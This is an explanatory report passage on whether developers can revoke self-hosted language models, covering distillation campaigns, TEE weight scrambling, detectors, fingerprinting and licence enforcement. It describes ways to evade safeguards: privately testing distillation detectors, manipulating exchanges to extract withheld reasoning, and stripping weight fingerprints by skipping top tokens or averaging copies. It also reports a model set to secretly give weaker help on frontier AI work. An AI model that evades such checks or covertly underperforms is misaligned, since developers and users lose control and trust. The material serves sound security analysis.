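The 2026 attacks differ in how much the customer must do before losing access. Saini and colleagues' attack needs the TEE to process more than 14,000 inputs for a single layer of LLaMA-3 8B. If the TEE's software stops at the end of a lease, a customer who hasn't finished can't continue. Zhou and colleagues' attack uses some answers from the working model, which the customer can collect early and analyse later. Liu and colleagues' attack needs only the scrambled files and the public model, so a former customer could begin it a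 year after the developer revoked the licence.

A former customer can also keep the scrambled files and wait for someone to publish a better attack. Ordinary encryption is much safer in this respect, so a developer whose customers have servers with full-sized TEEs has little reason to use a scrambling scheme.

Scrambling makes more sense for a company that sells a small translation model for phones, where the alternative may be to ship readable weights.

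## Can a customer copy a sealed model by learning from its outputs?

A customer who can't read a model's weights can still train another model on its answers. In this technique, called distillation, the original model is the teacher and the new one is the student. Distillation works even if the trusted execution environment (TEE) is perfectly secure, because a model is useless unless its answers leave the TEE. The student is usually weaker than its teacher, but it belongs to the customer, and the developer can't revoke it.

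### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a company wants to copy the programming ability of a sealed model on its own server. It starts with a base model, probably an open-weight one, and collects many thousands of programming tasks. It gives each task to the sealed model, saves the answers and throws out bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains the base model on the rest. For each token in an answer, the training adjusts the base model's weights to make the sealed model's next token more likely.

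The adjustments aim to reduce a number called the loss:

loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for a possible next token w, q(w) is the student's, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "Take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 70 percent, "water" 25 percent and "milk" 5 percent. If the serving software reveals these numbers, the student can learn all three from one request. If it reveals only text, the customer sees "food" and has to treat its probability as 100 percent. But a customer who asked a hundred times would see "food" about 70 times, "water" about 25 times and "milk" about 5 times, so hiding the probabilities slows the copying but doesn't prevent it.

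Reasoning traces, the working that many models write before their final answers, are more valuable for hard problems than final answers alone because they show how the teacher reached them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent.

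### How much ability the student gains

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours the successful attempts. They trained models from several families on the same mathematics questions, usually with a 14-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen as the teacher. In almost every case, a student trained only on the teacher's answers did worse than the same base model trained by reinforcement learning. Students trained by distillation and then reinforcement learning did best.

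Distillation widened the range of problems a student model could solve if it had many attempts, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to succeed on the first. A customer who wants a good copy therefore has to use reinforcement learning as well as save answers. Reinforcement learning usually takes more computing power than any other part of this later training, and it needs engineers who know how to run it.

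The result also depends heavily on the base model. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do some of the time, so a weak base model limits the result. The base model can also change which method works better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unlike the others, gained more from distillation than from reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues lacked the computing power to test the combined method on students with more than 3 billion weights, so their results are weak evidence of how closely a large student could match a frontier model.

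AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, states that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a smaller one. It describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University collected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. So few examples can't teach a model everything o1 knew, but Qwen2.5-72B was already capable and needed only some of o1's skills.

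A customer may need only some of a sealed model's skills. A bank that uses one to summarise contracts, for example, could lose access to it and be content with a student model, trained on its outputs, that does only that task well.

A developer that withdraws a dangerous model mainly needs to know whether a copy would have the same dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that distillation can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. The teacher's safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic gives no figures for this finding and has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. If the finding is right, a developer can't keep a dangerous ability from being copied just by blocking questions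 about it.

### The campaigns of 2026

The best evidence of large-scale distillation comes from hosted models, whose developers can count the requests. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax.

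Later counts were much higher. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, and had accused six other Chinese laboratories.

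These totals overstate the amount of training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July 2026, to obtain reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users. The operators got the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. A customer could try the same thing on a model sealed inside a TEE.

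The accused laboratories have said little in public about the 2026 figures. Javaheri and colleagues cite published rebuttals of allegations against DeepSeek that surfaced in 2025 and have come up again since. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July 2026 that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments. A US official said Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

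The US government's main new measure is a Commerce Department rule that, since 19 November 2026, has required licences that limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. This makes it harder to train a student model but doesn't stop anyone from collecting answers to train it on. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation itself as of mid-October. The Senate's proposed defence bill would stop the Pentagon from buying or using a list of Chinese models and any model substantially derived from them through distillation, but it wouldn't switch any of these models off.

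### Why a sealed model is more exposed than a hosted one

Anthropic and OpenAI could discover these campaigns because the requests passed through their servers. Anthropic looked for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at a few abilities, and for accounts that shared payment methods or sent synchronized requests. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. By October, according to 许, Anthropic was acting against some accounts less than two hours after an attack began.

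The developer of a self-hosted model normally has none of this information, because the questions and answers stay with the customer. The customer doesn't need fake accounts, because it has a legitimate copy. Unless a meter runs inside the TEE, only the speed of the hardware limits the number of requests.

Suppose a company's server produces 2,000 tokens per second in total when many requests run at once, and an average answer with its reasoning is 3,000 tokens long. The server can then produce 57,600 answers a day, or about 403,000 a week. In twelve weeks, that comes to 4.8 million answers, or 14.5 billion tokens. Even if the company's staff use the model for 60 hours a week, the server could still produce about 259,000 answers a week at night and on weekends.

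The following table shows how long this server would take to match the numbers in published cases. The figures for the five laboratories are Anthropic's minimum counts.

| Who collected the answers | Number and period | Time on the example server |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | About 5,000 answers from o1 | 2 hours |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 exchanges in 20 days | 1 week |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million in 17 days | 8 weeks |
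| DeepSeek | 12.1 million in 14 days | 30 weeks |
| Moonshot | 23 million from May to July | 13 months |
| Alibaba | 151 million from May to July | 7 years |

A single server is therefore far too slow to match Alibaba's campaign, but it could produce as many answers as Zhipu's in two months. The customer may not need that many, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the laboratories took.

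Ordinary use also creates a training set. A hospital that saves its doctors' questions and the model's answers for two years will have a large one, even if it never planned to copy the model. Sealing the weights does not protect these records, which sit on the hospital's own disks, where a new owner or an intruder could take them. A market for such records already exists. Anthropic reports that SenseTime, another Chinese laboratory, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors.

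The laboratories in Anthropic's reports used false identities, whereas the developer of a self-hosted model knows its customers and could refuse to sell such a laboratory a server. This helps much less if an approved customer secretly lets someone else use its server.

### Budgets and detectors inside the TEE

A work budget counted in answers could replace the developer's oversight, but the limit is difficult to choose. A hospital with 1,000 employees who each ask 20 questions a day would need 20,000 answers a day, or 1.8 million over 90 days. That limit would cut the example server's output by almost two-thirds, which would slow a large distillation campaign. But someone who diverted 5 percent of the budget to distillation would still have 90,000 answers after 90 days, more than eight times as many examples as the Shanghai researchers used. A budget small enough to prevent this would not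 give the hospital's employees all the answers they need.

The software could instead detect and refuse requests that fit a suspicious pattern, such as thousands of variations on one prompt. Anthropic's detector for attempts to extract reasoning wrongly blocks less than 0.1 percent of requests, according to 许. At that rate, the hospital would see up to 20 wrongful refusals a day, which its staff could probably tolerate if they could appeal.

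A detector is much easier to evade when the attacker can practise in private. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over twelve thousand test requests to find out which would get past Anthropic's defences. Most failed, and because Anthropic hosted the model, it could study the attempts and respond. On an air-gapped server, the customer could run the same kind of test for months without the developer seeing it, and the developer would go on shipping the same detector.

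The detector could report suspicious activity to the developer when the machine renews its lease. A brief report, such as the number of refused requests, would reveal little about the customer's data. But a bank or ministry that bought a private system may object to any software that monitors its employees' questions, even if the questions stay on its premises.

### Withholding the reasoning

A developer can build the approved software so that probabilities and reasoning traces never leave the TEE. This defence transfers best to a customer's premises because it doesn't require anyone to watch the requests. Customers who use the probabilities to judge a model's confidence would lose that information.

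Hosted services have become much better at protecting reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, summarised in O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new methods reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. That estimate includes the effects of banning accounts and charging for blocked requests, neither of which would work on a customer's own server.

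Researchers disagree about how much withholding the reasoning hinders copying. Javaheri and colleagues found that a student can learn from an approximation of the reasoning, inferred from the summaries and answers that users can see. After reinforcement learning, such a student improved about as much as one trained on the full reasoning. They conclude that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct the general line of thought. But OpenAI found that students trained on the exact reasoning still did better after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

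These results may not conflict. Javaheri and colleagues used small models and mathematics problems, while OpenAI tested programming and defensive security and did less reinforcement learning afterwards. Anthropic's 8.6-point gap between full reasoning and summaries could also shrink if the students were trained further. Withholding reasoning probably makes distillation more expensive, especially for long tasks, but a customer with enough GPUs can make up at least some of the difference.

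Hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers. O’Shei argues that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong. Hiding parts of the answer would hurt customers more. Removing steps from a proof, for example, would make it less useful for training a student model, but also less useful to the mathematician who asked for it.

### Watermarks and answers that teach badly

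A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. The software uses a secret key to favour certain tokens slightly, and someone with the key can later test whether those tokens appear unusually often in a long enough text. A student model trained on enough watermarked text may reproduce the pattern, which would be evidence that it learned from the watermarked model's outputs.

The pattern would have to survive the customer's efforts to remove it, such as rewording the answers, mixing in other data and training the student further. Gomes lists watermarking among the defences against distillation but treats it as a way to trace text afterwards, not to prevent misuse. The developer would also need to see the student's output, which is unlikely if the student never leaves the customer's building.

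A more aggressive defence changes the teacher's answers so that they look useful but make poor training material. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a method of this kind, at three strengths. It reduced the teacher's own performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent, and made the students worse at first. But after reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers, and better than a model that had never learned from the teacher. The strongest version did lasting damage to students, mainly because the teacher had become so bad.

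The test used very small models, but the teacher's drop in performance would be a problem for models of any size. Few hospitals would pay for a model that its developer had deliberately made 10 percent worse, particularly if they could get an unaltered one elsewhere.

Secretly altering answers can also damage trust. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model would, without telling users, give less effective help with developing frontier AI models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). After a backlash, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

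Anthropic never applied those hidden changes to suspected distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's policy of passing such requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. A sealed server could do the same if the developer included a second, weaker model. This would be more honest than spoiling the answers, but it would still depend on a detector that the customer can test in private.

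Developers also forbid distillation in their contracts. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. These terms barely affect honest customers, but developers have to enforce them through the courts.

### What revocation can still do

Revocation ends the supply of new answers. This matters most if the customer has only begun to collect them, or still needs the teacher to grade the student's work. But the customer can keep collecting answers until the lease expires. With a 120-day lease, the example server could produce another 6.9 million answers after the developer decided to revoke the model. A shorter lease or a budget in the TEE would reduce that number.

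Revocation also denies the customer later versions of the model. Distillers evidently value these. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that better safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay of Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If that is correct, cutting off access to a teacher model can slow a rival that is trying to keep up with the frontier. Losing later versions matters much less to a customer that only wants to continue its current work.

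The developer cannot revoke a finished student model, because it runs on the customer's own weights, needs no key from the broker and has no lease to expire. The customer can also use the saved answers again a year later to train a better open-weight base model.

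## Why can one leaked copy undo revocation everywhere?

A leaked copy of the weights is as capable as the original and needs no permission to run. If one customer extracts the weights and posts them online, everyone else can download them, including customers the developer has already cut off. A developer with 100 customers therefore has to protect the weights at all 100 sites, because attackers need to succeed at only one. This asymmetry is usually called "break once, run anywhere".

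### The darknet argument

Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft first stated the problem clearly in their 2002 paper, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They assumed that some users can copy any widely distributed work, that people will copy it if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. If so, copy protection can only delay the spread of a popular film or song, because one expert's copy can supply everybody else.

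Internet connections are much faster now than in 2002. A model with 397 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a gigabit connection can transfer that in under two hours. People also want to copy models, judging by how quickly earlier leaks spread.

The assumption of wide distribution fits self-hosted models less well. Biddle and colleagues were considering sales to "thousands or millions of practically anonymous users", and they excluded industrial and military secrets. A self-hosted model may go to a hundred customers whom the developer knows by name, so it starts out closer to an industrial secret. But once someone posts the weights, they spread the same way pirated films do.

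The paper adds that even weak protection works well if people share only within small, isolated groups. Similarly, a customer who extracts a model's weights may keep them secret. If a state laboratory does this, the developer can't revoke that copy but can still revoke everyone else's. An employee or a hacker could still take the secret copy later and publish it.

Biddle and colleagues also warned about "break-once, break everywhere" weaknesses, where a method that breaks one device works on every other device of that type. Film studios have good reason to fear these weaknesses because the same method will also unlock films they release later. A model developer is vulnerable even if each customer's server requires a completely new attack, because all the servers hold the same weights and an attacker only needs to break into one.

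### The chance of at least one leak

If each of n sites has an independent chance p of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 percent, one site has a 99 percent chance of staying secure. The chance that two sites both stay secure is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent, and each further site multiplies that chance by 0.99.

| Number of sites | At least one leak, if each site has a 1% chance | At least one leak, if each site has a 0.1% chance |
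|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |

These percentages are illustrative. To keep the overall chance of a leak below 5 percent with 100 sites, the developer would need to reduce each site's chance to about 1 in 2,000. The risk also grows with time, just as it does with more sites. If the chance is 1 percent per site per year, 20 sites over five years carry the same 63 percent risk as 100 sites over one year.

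Leak risks are correlated across sites because many sites use the same processors. Suppose each of 100 sites has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in an ordinary year, and a 5 percent chance in a year when researchers publish a working attack on its hardware. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 percent in an ordinary year and over 99 percent in a year with a published attack. If such attacks appear one year in five, each site's average risk is still about 1 percent a year, but the chance of at least one leak in a year picked at random is 27 percent, compared with the 63 percent given by the simple formula, which assumes sites are independent. The formula therefore overstates the risk in most years and understates it after a disclosure like DDRop.

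Customers also differ greatly in motive and skill. If 99 hospitals and banks each have a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a copy, and one rival laboratory has a 30 percent chance, the overall chance of a leak is about 37 percent. Without the laboratory, it falls to about 9 percent. Refusing one dangerous customer can therefore reduce the risk more than improving security at all the others.

### LLaMA and miqu

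Two well-known leaks show what happens to a model once a readable copy gets out. They provide little evidence about how effectively sealed hardware would protect a model, because in both cases the developer had given outsiders weights they could copy.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It approved researchers case by case and gave them the weights for noncommercial use. On 3 March, about a week later, someone posted a link to a torrent of the weights on the forum 4chan. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from each other instead of from a central server.

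Meta did not deny the leak and sent takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub. In its notice to GitHub, Meta called the posted model an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties", according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Both sites complied, but the torrents had no central host that could remove them. Biddle and colleagues had described the same pattern in music, where lawyers closed central servers and people moved to networks that had none. Neither Vice nor CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* named a leaker. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who looked for it.

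The second leak came from a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so the company could start working with a few customers quickly. He said the leaked copy carried a watermark, but not whether the watermark had identified the customer.

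Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit, but Mistral did not demand a takedown, and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article. The leaked version was quantised (it stored each weight less precisely to save memory), and another user had already made an unquantised version from it. According to The Decoder, miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had openly released, in most early tests by users.

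Mistral's relaxed reaction made sense because the model was old and Mistral had shared it fairly freely. A developer that had withdrawn a model for safety reasons would want every copy deleted, but Meta's experience suggests that the developer could get only the most visible copies taken down.

### Thefts from hosting companies

Weights can also leak from a company that hosts them. In October 2026, hackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the hackers used internal credentials and that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists unfinished model weights among the exposed data. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development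 machines through an outside cloud provider.

*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes the group behind the first attack as financially motivated. Fireworks linked the attacks to a wider pattern of criminals hijacking companies' access to language models and reselling it. The customers whose unfinished models were exposed had done nothing disloyal, so a developer who checks only its customers' motives will underestimate the chance of a leak.

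A leak of access is much easier to reverse than a leak of weights. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because it was good at finding security flaws. David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. The intruders were using a hosted model, so Anthropic could close their accounts. If those organisations had held readable weights, the same people could have caused a leak that nobody could reverse.

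### Costly hardware, missing updates and cautious companies

A leaked model is harder to use than a pirated film because it needs expensive hardware. On 4 March 2023, the day after the torrent appeared, one user reported running the smallest LLaMA model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory (gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023)). A high-end gaming card could provide that much, but a model of 800 gigabytes is far too large for any home computer. Quantising it from two bytes per weight to half a byte would shrink it to about 200 gigabytes but reduce its quality somewhat.

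The cost of hardware keeps most individuals from running a large model at home, but not from using it. A criminal group can rent GPUs, and one person with a suitable server can sell access to thousands of others. Cost is even less of a barrier for a former customer, who already owns a server that ran the model.

The leaked copy also gets no updates, which matters a lot to a business but little to someone who wants the model for one harmful purpose. Outsiders can train the leaked weights further.

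Biddle and colleagues thought that goods sold to companies faced less danger from piracy, because companies mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks. The same is probably true of models, so a leak may cost the developer surprisingly few sales. But like licence checks, these obstacles mostly deter people who would have obeyed a revocation anyway.

### How a developer marks each customer's copy

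A developer can make leaking riskier for customers by giving each one a slightly different copy of the weights. If a copy turns up online, the developer can use the differences to tell which customer it came from. These marks are in the weights themselves, unlike the text watermarks a developer might use to detect distillation.

One common method teaches the model a secret question and answer. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) used an early version on models that sort inputs into categories, and found no noticeable effect on the models' main task. To trace customers, the developer could train the bank's copy to answer a nonsense question with "copper" and the hospital's copy to answer it with "willow". If a suspicious website offers a similar model, the developer can ask it the question and see which word comes back. *CLMTracing* (2025) marks each user's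 copy of a code-writing model, using meaningless strings as the secret questions.

Such tests can work against people who don't expect them. In 2024 the makers of the model Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders' tests showed that it derived from another team's model. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites that case as one of its motivating examples, then examines what happens when the person running the stolen model tries to defeat the tests.

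Researchers attacked ten marking schemes designed to prove who owns a model. For eight of them, none of the secret questions produced a valid match afterward. For the other two, 94 and 65 percent of the questions failed. The models remained useful to ordinary users.

The simplest attack exploits how a marked model memorises its secret answer. That answer is usually the model's most likely response by a wide margin, so the attacker's software skips the few most likely tokens at the start of each reply. If the secret answer is "Paris", the model might begin with "The" instead and fail a strict test. Skipping good tokens makes ordinary answers worse, so a better version does it only when the model is unusually confident. Other marking schemes use secret questions that look like random characters, which the attacker's software can filter out.

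These attacks help someone who runs a stolen model behind a website. They are much less useful to someone who posts the file, because the developer can download it and test it without going through the attacker's software. The leaker would have to remove the mark from the weights before posting them.

### Customers who combine their copies

Two customers can try to remove their marks by averaging their copies. Suppose the developer marks one weight by storing it as 0.52 in the bank's copy and 0.48 in the hospital's. The average is 0.50, which points to neither. In general, for two copies A and B, the colluders calculate:

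combined model = αA + (1 − α)B, where α is between 0 and 1

*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that existing fingerprinting methods for image generators are widely vulnerable to customers combining their copies. The combined model's mark doesn't reliably match any of those customers. The paper proposes copies that stop working properly when combined.

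Another defence gives each customer a long code instead of one mark. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) uses codes designed so that if several customers combine their copies, the resulting code still resembles theirs more than an innocent customer's. The developer first queries the suspected model without seeing its weights, and can use the result to seek access to them for a closer check. The method identified leakers in tests on models that sort inputs into categories, which are much simpler than large language models.

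For sealed models, collusion takes more work because both customers have to extract their weights first. It is also risky because colluders can't reliably estimate how likely the owner is to detect them, as *BlackCATT* (2026) points out for models that several organisations train together. Biddle and colleagues similarly noted that someone who tries to remove a mark from a film or piece of music can't confirm that it worked.

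### What a mark can prove

A matching mark is statistical evidence and can be wrong. If a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly matching any one customer, a developer who checks 100 innocent customers has about a 10 percent chance of accusing at least one. Longer codes can make false matches much rarer, but the developer has to set the threshold for a match before it has a suspect.

Even a correct match only identifies whose copy leaked. The customer can blame a hacker, as Fireworks' customers could, or an employee acting alone, as in the miqu case. The customer can also claim that the developer's staff leaked the file, since the developer made every marked copy. Signed delivery records would help answer that claim, especially if the developer kept no readable version of each customer's copy.

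Marks therefore mainly deter customers who have something to lose. A bank that knows its copy is traceable has a strong reason to watch its staff. As with pirated discs, tracing a leak requires a published copy to examine, and it doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded.

### When a leaked model is out of date

The commercial damage from a leak depends on how far the model is ahead of those that anyone can download legally. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, four and a half months after the LLaMA leak, and allowed many commercial uses, so most people then had little reason to use the leaked version. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) cites researchers who say open-weight models are helping China close the gap with the United States. A smaller gap should shorten the time that an American model is worth stealing.

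Suppose free models take a year to match a newly released protected model. A leak in the ninth month then gives pirates only a three-month advantage, and a leak after the first year gives them almost none, so the developer needs to keep the weights secure for only a year. If each of 100 sites has an independent 1 percent chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak before free models catch up is still 63 percent. If they catch up in six months, it falls to about 39 percent.

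A dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear, so its age is less reassuring. Leaking it adds little harm only if people can already get the same dangerous help from a free model, or if some outside defence has made that help useless. A general chatbot may have a free equivalent within months, but a specialised model for biological research might not have one for years.

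## What can contracts and courts do when the technical switch fails?

A licence still binds a customer who has extracted the weights and moved them to an air-gapped machine. The developer can demand that the customer delete the model, claim compensation and seek a court order. All of these work by persuading or frightening the people who control the copy into complying.

### What the licences require

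Vendors of self-hosted models write much stricter terms than companies that publish weights for download. Cohere's *Client License Agreement* and Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) cover models that customers buy through another company and can run on their own machines. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) and Mistral AI's research licence cover downloadable weights.

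| Licence | What lets the vendor end it | What the customer must delete | Certificate of deletion | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | A material breach not corrected within 14 days, or insolvency | The products, within 5 days | If Cohere asks | On 10 days' notice |
| Mistral AI, through a reseller | A material breach not corrected within 30 days, among other grounds | All copies, including customised ones, within 7 days | Always | Once a year, on 30 business days' notice |
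| Meta, Llama 4 | Any breach | The model and its documentation, with no deadline | None | None |
| Mistral AI, research | Any breach | Every copy, including modified ones, with no deadline | None | None |

A Cohere customer who ignores a notice of breach has at least 19 days before it must delete the model, and a Mistral customer who gets the full correction period has 37 days. Both vendors can audit for a year after the contract ends. For customers who buy directly, Mistral AI (2026) has to give only ten business days' notice, can send its own staff, and requires access to the customer's premises and computers.

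Mistral's reseller terms also let it suspend or terminate access if continued use could cause risk or harm to anyone, which would presumably cover a model that turns out to be dangerous. But the same terms state that Mistral has no access to the infrastructure, so if the model runs on the customer's own servers, the customer has to carry out the suspension.

Meta's licence has no such safety ground. Meta can terminate it only for a breach, though a user who sues over intellectual property in Llama also loses the licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has the same termination clause. If Meta discovered that one of these models was dangerous, it could ask users who had complied with the licence to delete the model, but the licence wouldn't oblige them to.

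### Why a deletion certificate is hard to check

The customer writes its own certificate. Neither Cohere's nor Mistral's terms specify who has to sign it or what evidence must accompany it.

An auditor who visits afterwards has to establish that no copy of the weights remains. Searching the disks for files with the same cryptographic fingerprint as the original weights will find a forgotten backup, but it will miss a copy in which the customer has changed even one weight, because that completely changes the fingerprint. Encrypting the file or storing the weights less precisely also defeats the search. An 800-gigabyte model fits on a portable drive that an employee can take home, and the audit clauses give the customer at least ten days to do this.

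The auditor may learn more from talking to staff or from indirect evidence, such as GPUs that stay busy after the customer has supposedly stopped using the model. Courts have also begun to expect better evidence. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that a court that has ordered a company to stop using protected information may not accept a layperson's unsupported assurance of compliance, and suggests hiring technical experts to verify it.

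A trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of hardware, helps somewhat because it could sign evidence that it has erased the key to the weights. That is better than a manager's promise, but it covers only one TEE at one moment. A customer who extracted the weights in March could still produce genuine evidence of erasure in June.

The certificate's main value is probably legal. A customer who keeps a copy by accident has an excuse, but one who signs a certificate and keeps running the model has lied in writing. Mistral's reseller terms do not cap liability for fraud, or for breaching the licence or its confidentiality rules. The employee asked to sign may also refuse, or insist on a proper search.

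### Damages and injunctions

Damages are the ordinary remedy for a broken contract. The developer has to prove the breach and the size of its loss, which is easy if a bank used a model for a year without paying and the price is in the contract. Proving a loss is much harder if the developer had withdrawn the model from sale, because the developer has lost no fees and any wider harm may not have happened yet.

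The developer can't simply claim everything the customer earned with the model either. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a case in which a jury awarded about $75 million for stolen business information. A federal appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the claimant had failed to separate the value of the secrets from the defendant's other commercial success. A developer suing a bank would face the same problem, because the bank's profits depend on many things besides its language model.

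Damages also don't stop the customer from running the model. A rich customer may treat them as a late licence fee, so a developer that wants the model shut down needs an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

American courts can grant a temporary restraining order within days and a preliminary injunction within weeks or months. The injunction usually lasts until the case ends. The developer normally has to show that it is likely to win, that money couldn't repair the harm, and that an order would be fair to both sides and to the public. A hospital that depends on the model could reasonably argue that an order would be unfair, at least until it can install a replacement.

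Two recent cases show how much the timing of an injunction depends on the defendant. Juries.ai, which makes software that simulates juries, got a permanent injunction against its fired cofounder, with his or her agreement, less than a month after suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025). The software company Moement sued a rival in April 2022 over trade secrets, copyright and breach of contract, and the court heard its request for a permanent injunction more than three years later, in July 2025, according to the U.S. District Court's *Order re Plaintiff's Motion for Permanent Injunction*. By then, a model from 2022 would have had little commercial value.

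An early court order may even forbid deleting the model, since the files are evidence. In April 2026 a judge in California barred a company that provides data services to AI developers from using, disclosing or destroying information it had allegedly taken from a competitor (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026)). A developer may therefore have to accept that a copy of its model will be preserved, ideally by a neutral expert, until the case is over.

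If the customer disobeys an injunction, an American court can hold it in contempt, fine it and, in extreme cases, jail the people responsible. French courts, which hear Mistral's disputes with most customers outside the United States, can order the customer to pay a penalty that grows with each day of delay.

### Trade secrets, copyright and broken locks

Misappropriation of trade secrets is probably the developer's best claim beyond the contract. In the United States, the developer must show that the weights are valuable because they are secret, that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret, and that the customer acquired, disclosed or used them improperly. Encryption and confidentiality clauses are good evidence of reasonable steps. Meta would struggle to make this claim about Llama 4, because it published the weights.

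Federal trade-secret law also offers an unusually fast remedy, which lets a judge in extraordinary circumstances order officers to seize property without warning the defendant. The developer would have to name the place to search and convince the judge that the customer would otherwise hide or destroy the material. The seizure could secure a server at a known location, but not a drive that nobody can locate.

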